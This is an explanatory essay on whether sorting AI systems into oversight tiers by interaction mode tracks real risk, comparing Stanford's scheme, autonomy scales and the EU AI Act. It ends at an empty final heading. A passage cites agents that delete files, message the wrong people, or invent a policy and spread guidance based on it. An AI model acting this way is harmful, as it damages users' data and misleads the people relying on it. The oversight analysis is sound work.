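# Does tiering AI oversight by interaction mode track the real risk of a system?

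## Interaction modes, oversight tiers and risk

Many governments that regulate artificial intelligence (AI), and many organisations that use it, sort systems into classes called oversight tiers and attach controls to each tier. The lowest tier might require a short checklist, and the highest might require human approval, regular review and a tested off switch. A scheme assigns systems to tiers by some attribute, its tier key. A common key is interaction mode, or how a system takes part in events. A read-only system retrieves and reports information, a conversational system exchanges messages with a person, and an autonomous system carries out actions itself. Schemes with this key put the lightest controls on read-only systems and the heaviest on autonomous ones, which makes sense only if risk rises in the same order.

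### Why oversight comes in tiers

Review takes expert time, which is always scarce. Financial regulators face the same problem. In its *Principles on risk-based supervision* (2026), written for itself and its national counterparts, the European Union's securities regulator, ESMA, says supervisors have to choose which risks to address because the market is large and their staff is limited. ESMA contrasts this with a rule-based approach, under which a supervisor tries to check every firm against every rule, however little danger the firm poses. A risk-based supervisor tolerates some risk so that it can supervise most closely where the danger looks greatest. Authorities typically score each risk for probability and for impact and multiply the two. Where there are too many firms to study individually, ESMA suggests detailed work on the large and complex ones and a cluster-based approach to the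 rest.

Tiers for AI systems are clusters of this kind. Fully assessing every system would use up the expert time that the tiers exist to save, so a scheme relies on a sign of risk that a person without special training can identify in a few minutes. Interaction mode fits that description, since whoever installs an assistant usually knows whether it can send email.

Stanford University's *AI Security Framework (AISF)* also lets staff deploy lower-risk systems after completing a checklist and certifying the systems themselves. The privacy and security offices assess only high-risk systems and outside products that the university has not approved. Stanford says it chose this approach to avoid "a bottleneck". *Risk levels*, a guide to the EU AI Act from Germany's Bundesnetzagentur, describes a similar principle, in which regulation gets stricter as the risk of an application rises. The vast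 majority of applications, including spam filters and customer service chatbots, face minimal rules or none.

An easily observed sign such as interaction mode is useful only if it is related to harm. The main argument that it is comes from *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts. The report argues that AI agents, systems that act with limited human oversight, pose heightened risks because people have less chance to intervene before a failure causes harm. Stanford University's *Responsible Agentic AI*, a guide for staff and students, gives everyday examples. An agent can send emails, edit files and run code, so its failures can go beyond "bad text" to deleted files, messages to the wrong people and restricted folders open to everyone. It can also invent a policy and send others guidance based on it. A read-only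 tool's mistake causes harm only after somebody reads it and acts on it.

### The terms

A search tool that finds and summarises a company's travel policy is read-only. A chatbot on a shop's website that explains how refunds work is conversational. An assistant that issues the refund, updates the customer's account and emails a confirmation is autonomous. These modes can overlap. A chatbot that can also issue refunds interacts through conversation but takes actions as well, so a tiering scheme needs a rule for whether the style of interaction or the effects determine its tier.

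A hazard is a way a system could cause harm, whether or not it has done so. Risk is the probability of harm combined with its severity. The EU AI Act defines risk the same way (European Commission, *Article 3*), as do Bengio and colleagues. Any comparison of risk also needs to state the amount of use. A fault that occurs once in a million queries will probably never appear in a tool with ten users, but it will occur about once a day in a service that answers a million queries daily.

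Autonomy is how much a system does between one point of human involvement and the next. It is lowest with a human in the loop, meaning that a person reviews each case before the system's output takes effect. An agent that stops for approval before every step is autonomous in its interaction mode, because it carries out the actions, but has very little autonomy. Researchers have proposed several scales for measuring autonomy. The scale in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) rests on the argument that autonomy is a design decision, because a developer can choose how far an agent runs by itself even when its capability and surroundings are held fixed.

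Capability is what a model, the trained program at the core of a system, can do, whether or not a deployment lets it. In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) add that capability refers to ideal conditions, with good prompting and ample resources, and that performance in realistic conditions may be very different.

Affordances are what a deployment lets a system reach and change: its tools, data, permissions and channels to the outside. Stix and colleagues, however, treat permissions separately, because a system may have access to a tool but lack the authority to use it. According to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires developers to examine affordances alongside capabilities and propensities (what a model tends to do, such as making things up), and counts the degree of human oversight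 among the affordances. In the terms used above, human oversight relates to autonomy.

Deployment context covers where people use a system, on whom and for what purpose, including the stakes, the scale and the vulnerability of those affected. Stix and colleagues compare two systems in the same armed force, one that transliterates archive documents and one used in targeting. A malfunction is not necessarily more likely in the targeting system, but its consequences would be far worse.

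To see how capability, affordances and autonomy differ, suppose a hospital installs the same language model three times. The first installation searches the drug manual and summarises what it finds. The second answers patients' questions about visiting hours and appointments in a chat window. The third has write access to the booking system and rearranges the next day's outpatient appointments overnight. All three have the same capability because they use the same model. The third has the widest affordances, because only it can change a record, and the most autonomy, because nobody looks at the result until morning.

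Suppose the hospital changes one thing at a time. If a clerk must approve each change to a booking, the booking agent keeps its affordances but loses most of its autonomy. If the hospital switches to a stronger model, capability rises but the permissions stay the same. If a nurse setting a newborn's dose types the same query into the drug search as a student revising for an exam, only the deployment context differs. A wrong figure would lose the student a mark but could seriously harm the newborn. That harm could be worse than any caused by a muddled appointment list, even though the drug search is read-only and the booking agent is autonomous.

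*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), which proposes tiered access to advanced AI, scores autonomy and domain separately from capability. It does so because equally capable systems can pose very different risks depending on how independently they act, and because the worst outcome of a given capability depends on the field.

### Stanford's risk levels

Stanford University's scheme for AI agents is a good example because it is short, public and recent, and because interaction mode is clearly visible in it. The university's *Know Your Risks* sets out three levels for systems that handle its administrative data, other data it classes as high risk, or protected health information.

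| Level | Features that place a system there | Stanford's examples | Oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Read-only actions (search, retrieve, summarise, cite); internal information only; low-risk data; no outside exposure; easy to reverse | AI-powered search, spam filters, research chatbot | Self-deployment checklist; owner keeps reassessing |
| Moderate | Structured analysis of internal business data; informs internal decisions; limited use of tools within set workflows | Customer service chatbots, budget forecasting, deepfake detection | As for Low, plus monitoring, accuracy tests and a route to a human |
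| High | Tool calls that affect sensitive data; autonomy across systems of record without human oversight; actions that are hard or impossible to reverse | Admissions screening, medical diagnosis aids, contract changes at scale | As for Moderate, plus human oversight, a Data Risk Assessment, annual review and a tested kill switch |

Judged by the features alone, risk closely follows interaction mode at both ends of the scale. Search and summary carry the least risk, and an agent that alters a system of record unsupervised carries the most. A system of record is a database that holds the official version of something, such as payroll or student grades.

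The examples do not follow that order. A medical diagnosis aid may only offer suggestions to a doctor, and an admissions screening tool may only rank files for a committee, yet both are rated High, evidently because of the weight of the decisions they inform. Chatbots are rated Low for research and Moderate for customer service, so conversation alone does not determine the level either. The German regulator counts customer service chatbots among the applications with minimal or no rules.

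The wording makes the mixture harder to apply than the table suggests. The High level covers systems that "handle and/or execute tool calls affecting" sensitive data. If reading a patient's file counts as handling, a diagnosis aid is clearly High, but so is nearly every system in the scheme's scope, because the scope depends on touching such data. If reading does not count, an aid that only advises meets none of the written criteria for High and qualifies only because it is in the list of examples. A system also qualifies for a level if it has any one of that level's features, so a read-only tool that informs internal decisions is both Low and Moderate, and the table has no rule for choosing between them.

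Alongside the levels, Stanford sorts every agent into one of three deployment categories, according to where it acts and who receives its output:

- Individual agents, such as ChatGPT or a coding assistant, work under one person's login and report mainly to that person. The main worry is sensitive data leaking out through prompts and attachments.
- Internal workflow agents, such as résumé screeners and IT ticket sorters, run on departmental credentials, often with elevated privileges. One misconfiguration can repeat itself across many records.
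- External-facing agents deal with applicants, patients, donors or the public. Admissions chatbots and patient-triage assistants belong here.

These categories depend on what a system can do and where it is deployed, so systems with the same interaction mode can fall into different categories. Even if a patient-triage assistant only talks, the "blast radius" of its errors, as Stanford University calls it, extends beyond the university. When one agent calls another, the controls for the highest category in the chain apply to every agent in it.

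Stanford uses three inputs to decide whether a system needs a Data Risk Assessment: the risk level, the agent category, and whether the product comes from an unapproved third party. In the resulting table of pathways, however, the category never changes what is required before launch. In all three categories, Low and Moderate systems from approved sources can go live on the deployer's own certification, and High systems cannot. The category affects oversight after launch, such as quarterly access reviews for internal workflow agents and continuous monitoring for external-facing ones. Review before launch therefore depends heavily on whether a system is rated Moderate or High, and the person who wants to deploy the system chooses that rating.

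### Four tests of a tier scheme

Whether a scheme of this sort tracks risk is a matter of evidence, and four tests can organise it.

The ordering test is whether higher tiers carry more risk than lower ones for the same amount of use. Accident counts cannot settle this without usage figures. They also reflect the effect of controls, so few accidents in the top tier could mean either that its systems were never very dangerous or that the kill switches and human approvals worked.

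A scheme can rank its tiers correctly by risk and still work poorly if the systems within a tier differ widely in risk. The likeness test checks for this, and ESMA asks for clusters of firms with sufficiently similar features for the same reason. All systems in a tier face the same minimum controls, so if their risks vary widely, some get too much oversight and others too little, even if the level is right on average. For example, Stanford's High level includes both critical infrastructure management and research participant screening.

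Under the error test, misclassification should be rare and have minor consequences when it happens. A system is misclassified if its tier's controls are clearly too light or too heavy for its actual risk, or if the tier doesn't describe how the system operates in practice. A dangerous system in a light tier reaches people without the check it needed, while a harmless one in a heavy tier takes up reviewers' time that another system could have used. The test matters more when deployers certify their own systems. Stanford holds deployers who certify inaccurately to its general disciplinary standards, which may deter carelessness but gives little help to someone interpreting an ambiguous criterion in good faith.

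Finally, a tier assignment passes the stability test if it remains correct as the system changes. AI systems change often, sometimes without any decision by their users, as when a vendor adds AI features to software an organisation already licenses. Stanford University requires a fresh classification after any of eight kinds of change, including access to new data, new tools or write permissions, a wider audience, a different underlying model, and an incident or near miss that reveals an unknown risk. Much of this depends on the deployer noticing and reporting the change. ESMA adds a duty for the supervisor, who should periodically check past assessments for accuracy and correct any errors.

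## How autonomy taxonomies sort systems

Since the 1970s, engineers have ranked machines by how much they do without a person, at first to plan how people and computers should share a job. Later authors adapted these scales for public policy, legal liability and patient safety. Tiers based on interaction mode are a similar kind of scale. Few of the designers set out to measure risk, so the purpose of each scale matters.

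### From undersea vehicles to four functions

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed ways to control undersea vehicles, with their sensors and mechanical arms, from a distance. Divers were then working close to the limits of safe depth, and no robot could handle varied underwater jobs alone. A computer could take over part of the work, though, and Sheridan and Verplank listed ten ways to divide it:

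- Level 1: the person does the whole job up to the point of handing it to the computer to carry out.
- Levels 2 to 4: the computer works out the options (2), also suggests one (3), or selects the action itself (4), but the person decides whether to do it.
- Level 5: the computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves.
- Level 6: the computer selects an action and tells the person in time to stop it.
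- Levels 7 to 9: the computer does the whole job and reports afterwards, either always (7), only when asked (8), or only if its program determines that the person should know (9).
- Level 10: the computer also determines whether to do the job at all.

Up to level 6, the scale mostly ranks how much control the person has over the decision. From level 7 to 9, it ranks how much the person finds out, which affects the chance of catching a mistake but not what the machine does. The level never depends on the task. If an operator approves each movement, a mechanical arm is at level 5 whether it is collecting a rock or closing a valve on a gas pipeline.

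*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) splits a job into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Designers can automate each function to a different degree, so a system gets four ratings instead of one. For example, a tool that monitors hospital patients, ranks them by their risk of getting worse and leaves the response to nurses rates high on gathering and analysis and low on choosing and acting. Its interaction mode is read-only, but a patient it ranks too low may wait too long for help.

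The model is a design aid. A designer picks a provisional level of automation for each function and checks how it would affect the people involved, for example their workload or their tendency to over-rely on the machine. Parasuraman and colleagues point out that automation changes people's work instead of simply replacing it, and can add new coordination tasks. The designer then considers how reliable the automation is and how serious the consequences of a wrong decision or action would be. Because the severity of those consequences helps determine the right level, the level cannot also be used to measure it.

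### The OECD's levels of action autonomy

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has a shorter scale. It is part of a framework that OECD (2022) designed to help policymakers describe AI systems, set up registries of them and, later, assess their risks. The framework has more than 30 criteria, covering matters such as the people affected, the economic sector, the data and the model. One criterion is action autonomy, which has four levels that the OECD traces to a 1987 typology from aviation:

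- None: the system cannot act on its output, and a person uses or ignores it at will.
- Low: the system acts if a person agrees (human in the loop).
- Medium: the system acts unless a person vetoes the action (human on the loop).
- High: the system acts without human involvement (human out of the loop).

These levels closely match the middle of Sheridan and Verplank's scale. Low corresponds to level 5 and medium to level 6. High covers every level above 6, whether or not the system reports its actions.

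Two of the OECD's worked examples show how far autonomy and stakes can diverge. The OECD rates a credit-scoring system as low in autonomy, but notes that loan applicants cannot opt out, that a disruption would affect essential services, and that the scores could affect equality, property and other rights. AlphaGo Zero, which plays the board game Go, is high in autonomy and has no effect on rights or well-being. A scheme based only on autonomy would put heavier controls on AlphaGo Zero than on the credit-scoring system. The OECD instead considers high autonomy most important where a system performs a critical function or could put rights at risk.

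OECD's *Enabling effective AI policies* (2022), the presentation that launched the framework, instead rates credit scoring as medium. Either rating could be correct for a particular bank. At one bank an employee may approve every loan, and at another the system's decisions may stand unless somebody intervenes. The level therefore depends on how a system is deployed, so a product category such as "credit scoring" has no single level.

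### User roles and autonomy certificates

Kevin Feng, David McDonald and Amy Zhang of the University of Washington wrote *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* for developers deciding how independently an agent should work. They define autonomy as the extent to which a developer designs an agent to operate without its user's involvement, and name each level after the user's role. To illustrate the levels, they imagine a user asking an agent at each level to explain how generative AI has affected the US economy since ChatGPT's release in 2022.

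| Level | User's role | How they share the work | The research request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and directs, and the agent helps on demand | The agent suggests searches and summarises reports the user opens |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and do tasks, and the user can take over at any time | The user edits the agent's plan and keeps the data analysis |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks for expertise and preferences | The user comments on the plan, and the agent rewrites it |
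| 4 | Approver | The agent contacts the user only when it is stuck or needs a sign-off | The user supplies passwords and confirms the report's format |
| 5 | Observer | The user can read logs and press an emergency off-switch | The agent delivers a finished report |

Feng and colleagues use the same model, tools and computer in all five versions to support their claim that autonomy is a design choice separable from capability. A developer can make a very capable agent consult its user before every action, or let a weak one run alone on a narrow task. They also distinguish autonomy from agency, which they define as the capacity to form and carry out an intention. Agency depends partly on an agent's tools, so it overlaps with affordances. An agent that runs all day in the background with only a calculator has high autonomy but low agency. One that has many tools and often asks for feedback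 is less autonomous but has more agency, and could probably do more damage with a single mistaken action.

The levels come with advice about where to use them. Level 1 suits high-stakes expert work, and level 4 suits tasks with many lower-stakes decisions. Level 5 may be justifiable in a closed environment where the agent's actions cannot affect the outside world. If developers follow this advice, the most dangerous jobs will go to the least autonomous agents. In practice, harm might not increase with the level, even if more autonomy would make any given job more dangerous.

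Feng and colleagues also propose autonomy certificates, which would state the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its model, prompts, tools and environment. To get one, a developer would give an outside body a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", a set of arguments and evidence that the agent behaves at the stated level and no higher. The outside body, which could be a government agency, a nonprofit or a company, would run private tests before issuing the certificate. A new tool or a different environment could invalidate the certificate, and the developer would have to renew it. For example, an agent that gains the ability to change a database may face new situations in which it should ask for approval.

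The certificates depend on a way to measure autonomy. In the proposed test, an agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it reaches the required success rate, it counts as level 5. If not, a user gives it more help in each round until it succeeds, and the help it needed determines its level. The test therefore separates autonomy from capability less cleanly than the definition suggests. An agent may need help because its developer built it to ask, or because its model is weak. If the developer switched to a stronger model and changed nothing else, the agent could succeed with less help and move up a level.

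A higher level does not necessarily mean more risk either, as an example from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* shows. Some AI companies treat an agent's ability to earn money on its own as a warning sign. A level 5 agent might be able to do this while a level 4 agent can't, because it has to stop for approval. If one click from the user is enough to let the level 4 agent continue, the two are about equally risky. Approval reduces risk only if the user might refuse, and Feng and colleagues worry that disengaged users will approve actions without much thought.

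### A gradient for clinical tasks

The most recent of these scales is for hospitals and clinics. Liu and Liu (2026), in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, published in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* (JMIR) in November 2026, respond to software that no longer stops at giving doctors advice. It can now prepare orders that are ready to send, communicate with patients and start procedures with many steps. Their gradient has five levels:

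- A0, informational support
- A1, advisory decision support
- A2, human-confirmed execution
- A3, bounded delegated action
- A4, adaptive autonomous management

A level applies to a particular task and action within a particular workflow, so one product can have several levels. The level depends on whether the system has authority to execute the action and whether a person authorises each case. Liu and Liu also record how much the system influences the decision, how far ahead its actions reach and whether its scope can change, but these describe the arrangement and do not determine its level.

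The boundary between A1 and A2 is action enablement. An A1 system might recommend a drug, leaving the doctor to write the prescription. An A2 system prepares a prescription that is ready to send, but a person must first give explicit, informed and case-specific authorisation. The distinction matters even though a human still decides, because accepting a finished order takes less effort than writing one, and a doctor who writes an order has to think about each part of it.

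Delegation separates A3 from A2. An A3 system can act within limits that a clinician or hospital has set in advance, without anyone authorising the individual case at the time. Any check of a particular action comes afterwards, if at all.

To manage these permissions, Liu and Liu propose that hospitals write an "automation scope of practice" recording what a system may do and under what conditions. An "autonomy safety case" would link that authority to evidence from the actual deployment and to the remaining risks. If the supporting conditions fail, the hospital should downgrade or suspend the action. Hospitals need not move to higher levels and may have good reason to stay at A1 or A2. Liu and Liu do not present the gradient as tested; their examples show how to classify systems, and they call for independent studies of whether people classify consistently and how the scheme affects care.

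### One hospital assistant on five scales

Suppose a hospital gives its ward doctors an assistant that works through the patient list overnight. It summarises each record, recommends a dose of blood thinner and prepares the prescription, which goes to the pharmacy once a doctor signs it in the morning. It also books follow-up blood tests by itself and sends the clinic a note of each booking. It asks a clerk for help only when it cannot find a free slot. The published definitions place it as follows:

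| Task | Ten levels (1978) | Four functions (2000) | Action autonomy (2022) | User role (2025) | Clinical gradient (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise the record | No clear level | High on gathering and analysis only | None | 4 | A0 |
| Recommend a dose | 3 | Also partly automates choosing | None | 4 | A1 |
| Prepare the prescription for signature | 5 | Also automates acting, after approval | Low | 4 | A2 |
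| Book the blood test | 7 | High on all four | High | 4 | A3 |

The scales disagree most clearly about the prescription. It is one step from the bottom of the OECD's scale because a doctor has to agree before anything happens, but one step from the top of the user-role scale because the assistant works through the whole list alone and contacts the doctor only for a signature. The OECD level depends on whether the final action needs permission, while the user-role level depends on how much the agent does between contacts. If a doctor instead went through one patient's record and asked the assistant to prepare the order, the user-role level would drop to 1. The OECD and clinical levels would not change, although the doctor would know far more about what they were signing.

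The scales also differ in how finely they divide advice. The OECD puts the summary and the dose recommendation at the same level, since the assistant can act on neither. Liu and Liu separate them. Only the user-role scale ranks the dose recommendation high, and it ranks the summary equally high. The recommendation ranks low on the ten-level scale, the OECD's scale and the clinical gradient, although a doctor who trusts a wrong dose could cause a serious bleed. The blood test booking is at or near the top of every scale. A bad booking can harm a patient too, but the clinic gets a note of it and may have days to correct it.

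Only one of the scales depends on how the doctor signs. If the doctor approves thirty prescriptions with a single click and reads none of them, the assistant stays at level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale and at low on the OECD's, because a person has formally agreed. But the arrangement no longer qualifies as A2, which requires informed authorisation of each case. In practice the hospital has, without deciding to, delegated the prescriptions to the assistant, as at A3.

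A scheme that assigns one tier to the whole product must choose among these results. If the riskiest-looking task sets the tier, the blood test bookings determine how closely the hospital oversees the dose recommendations. The recommendations would then get strict controls, which might turn out well, but only by accident. If the hospital removed the booking function, the product would drop to a lower tier on every scale except the user-role one, even though the dose recommendations would be just as dangerous.

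### The case for tiers based on autonomy

Despite these disagreements, autonomy can still be a useful basis for assigning tiers because it is quick to check. The hospital can look at the assistant's access rights and approval settings to see whether it can send a prescription without a signature. Measuring how often its dose recommendations are wrong takes far longer, and the hospital might have to repeat the measurement after every update.

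Deployers also control how much autonomy a system has. A hospital cannot make a supplier's model more accurate, but it can require a signature or remove the model's permission to change bookings. If more autonomy brings stricter controls, the hospital has a reason to grant only as much as it needs. Deployers have less control over a tier based on capability, because often they can change it only by buying another model.

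The strongest argument is that mode limits what a system can do directly. If the assistant has no write access, it cannot delete a record, even if its model performs badly or someone manipulates it. This holds even for untested models and unpredicted failures, as long as the software enforces the restriction. The restriction prevents only direct effects, so a doctor can still act on a wrong dose from the assistant.

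Autonomy levels can also help to settle who is responsible for a harm. The European technology policy think tank interface proposes five levels for AI agents and argues that liability should move towards developers as users lose control. It compares this with the UK's Automated Vehicles Act, which moves liability from the person in the car to the manufacturer or software developer once a vehicle reaches a certain level of autonomy. A court has to establish who could have prevented a harm, and autonomy is relevant to that however likely the harm was. A scale could therefore work well for assigning liability and still rank risks badly.

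One recent scale does treat the level as a guide to risk. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* gives each level a "relative risk profile". Risk is minimal at level 0, where digital tools are passive instruments, and "very low" at level 1, which covers both automated charting and systems that mark possible disease on X-rays. The clinician supervises level 1 tools continuously, and none of them can commit an action. But a clerical slip in a chart and a missed sign of disease have very different consequences. The shared rating is reasonable only if dentists catch both kinds of error about equally well, or if the consequences of the errors they miss are equally small.

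### What the levels leave out

In 2012 the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, told the military to give up autonomy levels after years of work on them. The board's report, *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems*, has a section headed "Defining Levels of Autonomy is Not Useful". Its task force had reviewed many department-funded studies and concluded that the levels did more harm than good because they focused attention on the computer rather than on its collaboration with the operator.

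Part of the argument is that a mission has no single level of autonomy. It consists of many functions, some of them simultaneous, and people and computers divide these differently as the mission goes on. A drone might follow its route automatically while a person controls the camera, then land itself. According to the Defense Science Board, Sheridan had offered a vocabulary for describing the state of the interaction at a given moment, but military planners misread it as a scale on which each vehicle had one fixed level. Sheridan remarked in 2000 that people had taken the published levels more seriously than expected.

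The task force also said that designers who concentrate on the machine's share of the work build systems that perform well in expected conditions and badly in others, so the armed forces need extra staff to fill the gaps. The Defense Science Board linked more autonomous platforms to new kinds of failure, including some that led to friendly-fire deaths. In its view, humans supervise every system at some level, so there are no fully autonomous systems, just as there are no fully autonomous soldiers. It wanted designers to record which functions the computer performs for each person in the chain of command, how that changes during a mission, and what the military gives up in exchange, such as the ability to adapt to surprises.

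This was advice about designing and buying drones, from a group that wanted the military to use more autonomy. The task force did not compare accident rates between levels, and its complaint about poor development plans matters little to a regulator. Its point about mixed levels does apply to oversight, as in the case of the hospital assistant. Liu and Liu address this by classifying each task separately, though the hospital then has to make many more decisions. For a similar reason, *Toward Autonomous Clinics*, a review of robots and AI in clinical care, recommends reporting autonomy on four dimensions: what the robot can do, what the AI can recommend, how far the workflow runs without input, and who approves, overrides and answers for the result.

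The point about collaboration is harder to build into a scale, because it depends on how people behave. *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery* argues that an AI system's actual influence on a decision matters more than whether it formally makes it. Advice can carry great weight if clinicians routinely defer to it, if it determines who gets treatment, or if the institution makes it hard to depart from. Suppose two hospitals use the same AI dose recommendations. In the first, doctors work out the dose before they see the recommendation. In the second, they must justify in writing any dose that differs from it. A wrong recommendation is much more likely to reach a patient in the second hospital. Liu and Liu would record this difference as decision influence, but they would classify the recommendation as A1 in both hospitals.

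## How the EU AI Act assigns risk categories

The EU AI Act sorts AI systems into legally binding tiers based mainly on intended use, which is an aspect of deployment context, and gives little weight to levels of autonomy. For example, software that ranks job applicants faces strict controls even if it only displays a list, while software that books their interviews by itself faces almost none. Interaction mode matters in a few places, mainly in the rules for systems that talk to people and in an exemption for systems that play a minor part in a decision.

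### The categories

The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, describes four levels of risk for AI systems. Separate rules apply to general-purpose models, the large trained models inside products such as chatbots.

| Category | Legal basis | What puts a system or model there | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable risk | Article 5 | One of nine prohibited practices | Ban |
| High risk | Article 6, Annexes I and III | A safety role in certain regulated products, or a use on a list | Requirements on accuracy, risk management and human oversight |
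| Transparency risk | Article 50 | Conversation with people, synthetic content and a few other features | Duty to inform people or mark content |
| Minimal or no risk | None | Everything else | No specific duties |
| General-purpose model with systemic risk | Article 51 | The model's capabilities | Risk management by the model's developer |

The nine prohibitions cover harmful manipulation, the exploitation of vulnerable people, social scoring, predictions that an individual will commit a crime, and untargeted scraping of images for facial recognition databases. They also cover emotion recognition at work and in education, biometric sorting by protected characteristics, real-time biometric identification by police in public places, and the generation of child sexual abuse material or of intimate images without consent. Several of these prohibitions combine a technique with a place or a purpose,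 so the same software can be illegal in one setting and legal in another. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) gives the example of emotion recognition, which an employer may not use on staff except for medical or safety reasons. A shop that used it on customers would have a high-risk system.

A system can be high-risk under Article 6 by two routes. The first covers AI that is a product regulated by the EU laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of one, if those laws require an outside body to assess the product. The Commission gives AI in robot-assisted surgery as an example. The second covers particular uses listed in Annex III, which fall into eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. This list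 is exhaustive, so a use missing from it is not high-risk by this route even if it causes serious harm.

Article 51 applies to general-purpose AI models. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing, explains that the Act regulates these models according to their capabilities, but AI systems according to their risks. A model has systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the law presumes once its training has taken more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. The number of operations is only a proxy for capability, but a developer can count it.

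The Commission can also designate a model as having systemic risk on other grounds. According to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive. This is the Act's clearest case of autonomy leading to a stricter category. The resulting duties fall on the model's developer, and a company that builds an agent on the model does not move up a category because of the designation.

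### Intended use as the main key

Article 3 also mentions autonomy, defining an AI system as one that is "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" and that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. The definition is meant to distinguish AI from other software. An agent that works unattended for hours and a tool that waits for each instruction can both meet it, and their difference in autonomy does not affect their risk category.

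Under the EU AI Act, a system's risk category depends on its intended purpose, which is the use that the provider (the company that develops or sells the system) describes in its instructions, sales materials, public statements and technical documents. For the uses listed in Annex III, the European Commission calls this purpose "the only relevant determinant" of whether a system qualifies as high-risk.

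Having a human in the loop does not in itself lower a system's risk category because, according to the Commission, human involvement cannot change what the system is for. Article 14 also requires human oversight of high-risk systems. If promising human review took a system out of the high-risk category, a provider could avoid all the duties of that category by offering to meet one of them.

The OECD autonomy level of credit scoring varies from bank to bank, but under the Act a system that scores individuals is high-risk at every bank. A system that scores only companies, using their balance sheets and other business data, is not high-risk, even if it works the same way. The Commission also interprets "decisions" about workers to include those a manager formally makes while relying heavily on the system's output, much as the EU's top court had done with credit scores under data protection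 law.

The draft guidelines contain a long list of hiring tools. Some of them, sorted by interaction mode, are:

| Hiring tool | Interaction mode | Draft classification |
|---|---|---|
| Organises CVs in a database that recruiters can search | Read-only | Exempt |
| Shows recruiters scores and a "top 5" list | Read-only | High-risk |
| Answers new employees' questions about policies and training | Conversational | Outside the hiring category |
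| Talks to applicants through an avatar and scores their answers | Conversational | High-risk |
| Books interviews and sends reminders | Autonomous | Exempt |
| Places job advertisements in front of selected social media users | Autonomous | High-risk |

Each mode includes one tool that is high-risk and one that is not. Oversight based on mode would be stricter for the interview scheduler than for the scoring tool, because the scheduler writes to calendars and contacts applicants. The European Commission reverses this order because scores help determine who gets a job, while it considers scheduling purely logistical. This may understate the scheduler's risk, because the scheduler in the draft also takes requests for sign language interpreters and longer interviews. If it drops a deaf applicant's request, that applicant could lose the job just as an applicant with a bad score could.

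### Where interaction mode returns

Article 50 makes interaction with people a trigger for transparency duties. According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission opens consultation on draft guidelines for AI transparency obligations*, a copy of a Commission press release, providers must tell people when they are interacting with an AI system and put machine-readable marks on AI-generated content. Deployers, the organisations that use the systems, must inform people about deep fakes, AI-generated publications on matters of public interest, and emotion recognition or biometric categorisation.

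The Act requires a chatbot's provider to make sure people know they are talking to an AI, whether the chatbot sells shoes or comforts the bereaved. This duty addresses the hazard that people may mistake a machine for a person, and does not require checking whether the chatbot's answers are accurate or safe. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) describe transparency risk as one of the Act's four categories, but it works more like an addition to the others. For example, an avatar that interviews and scores job applicants is high-risk, and its provider must also make sure applicants know that it is an AI.

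Mode also has some influence through Article 6(3), which releases a system from the high-risk category even though its use is in Annex III. The system must meet at least one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting school applications by grade level or detecting duplicate documents.
- It improves work that a person has already finished, for example by flagging contradictions in a completed report. A tool that proposes a substantially different answer does not qualify.
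- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, such as unusual grading by one teacher. It must not replace or influence the finished human assessment without proper human review.
- It prepares for an assessment, for example by finding the legal provisions that a benefits officer needs. A recommendation about the particular case goes beyond preparation.

Most of these tasks are read-only, but the exemption depends on whether the system materially influences the outcome of a decision, which a read-only tool can do. In the draft, a tool that files visa documents into fixed folders can be exempt, but not if it ranks them by merit or labels them "useful" or "less useful" to the officer. Influence on a decision can therefore change a system's category, but it does not change the level in Liu and Liu's clinical gradient.

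The amount of human involvement can help a provider show that a task is only procedural or preparatory, but adding a reviewer is not enough. A provider also cannot argue that its system is safe for some other reason. *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026), a post on the law firm blog Data Protection Report, likewise interprets the draft as allowing no general exemption for low-risk systems beyond the four conditions. The rules could therefore misclassify a harmless tool as high-risk because it meets none of the conditions, or wrongly exempt a tool that meets one, since the Commission accepts that certain risks might remain.

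A system with a use in Annex III is always high-risk if it profiles people, even if it meets one of the four conditions. Profiling means processing personal data automatically to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, reliability or performance at work. Sorting people by age or height is not necessarily profiling, because it may involve no judgement about them. The draft describes a tool that looks for inconsistencies in a company's hiring decisions. Such a tool could normally qualify for the exemption under the condition about patterns, but if it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics, it is profiling them and loses the exemption.

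The provider assesses for itself whether an exemption applies. Article 6(4), reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 6*, requires it to document the assessment before selling the system or putting it into service, and to register the system in an EU database. According to the draft guidelines, the provider should document the system's intended purpose, why the use falls under Annex III, which exemption condition applies and why the system does no profiling. National authorities can demand this documentation, evaluate the system themselves and order the provider to comply with the high-risk rules. They can also fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid those rules.

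### Four systems under the Act

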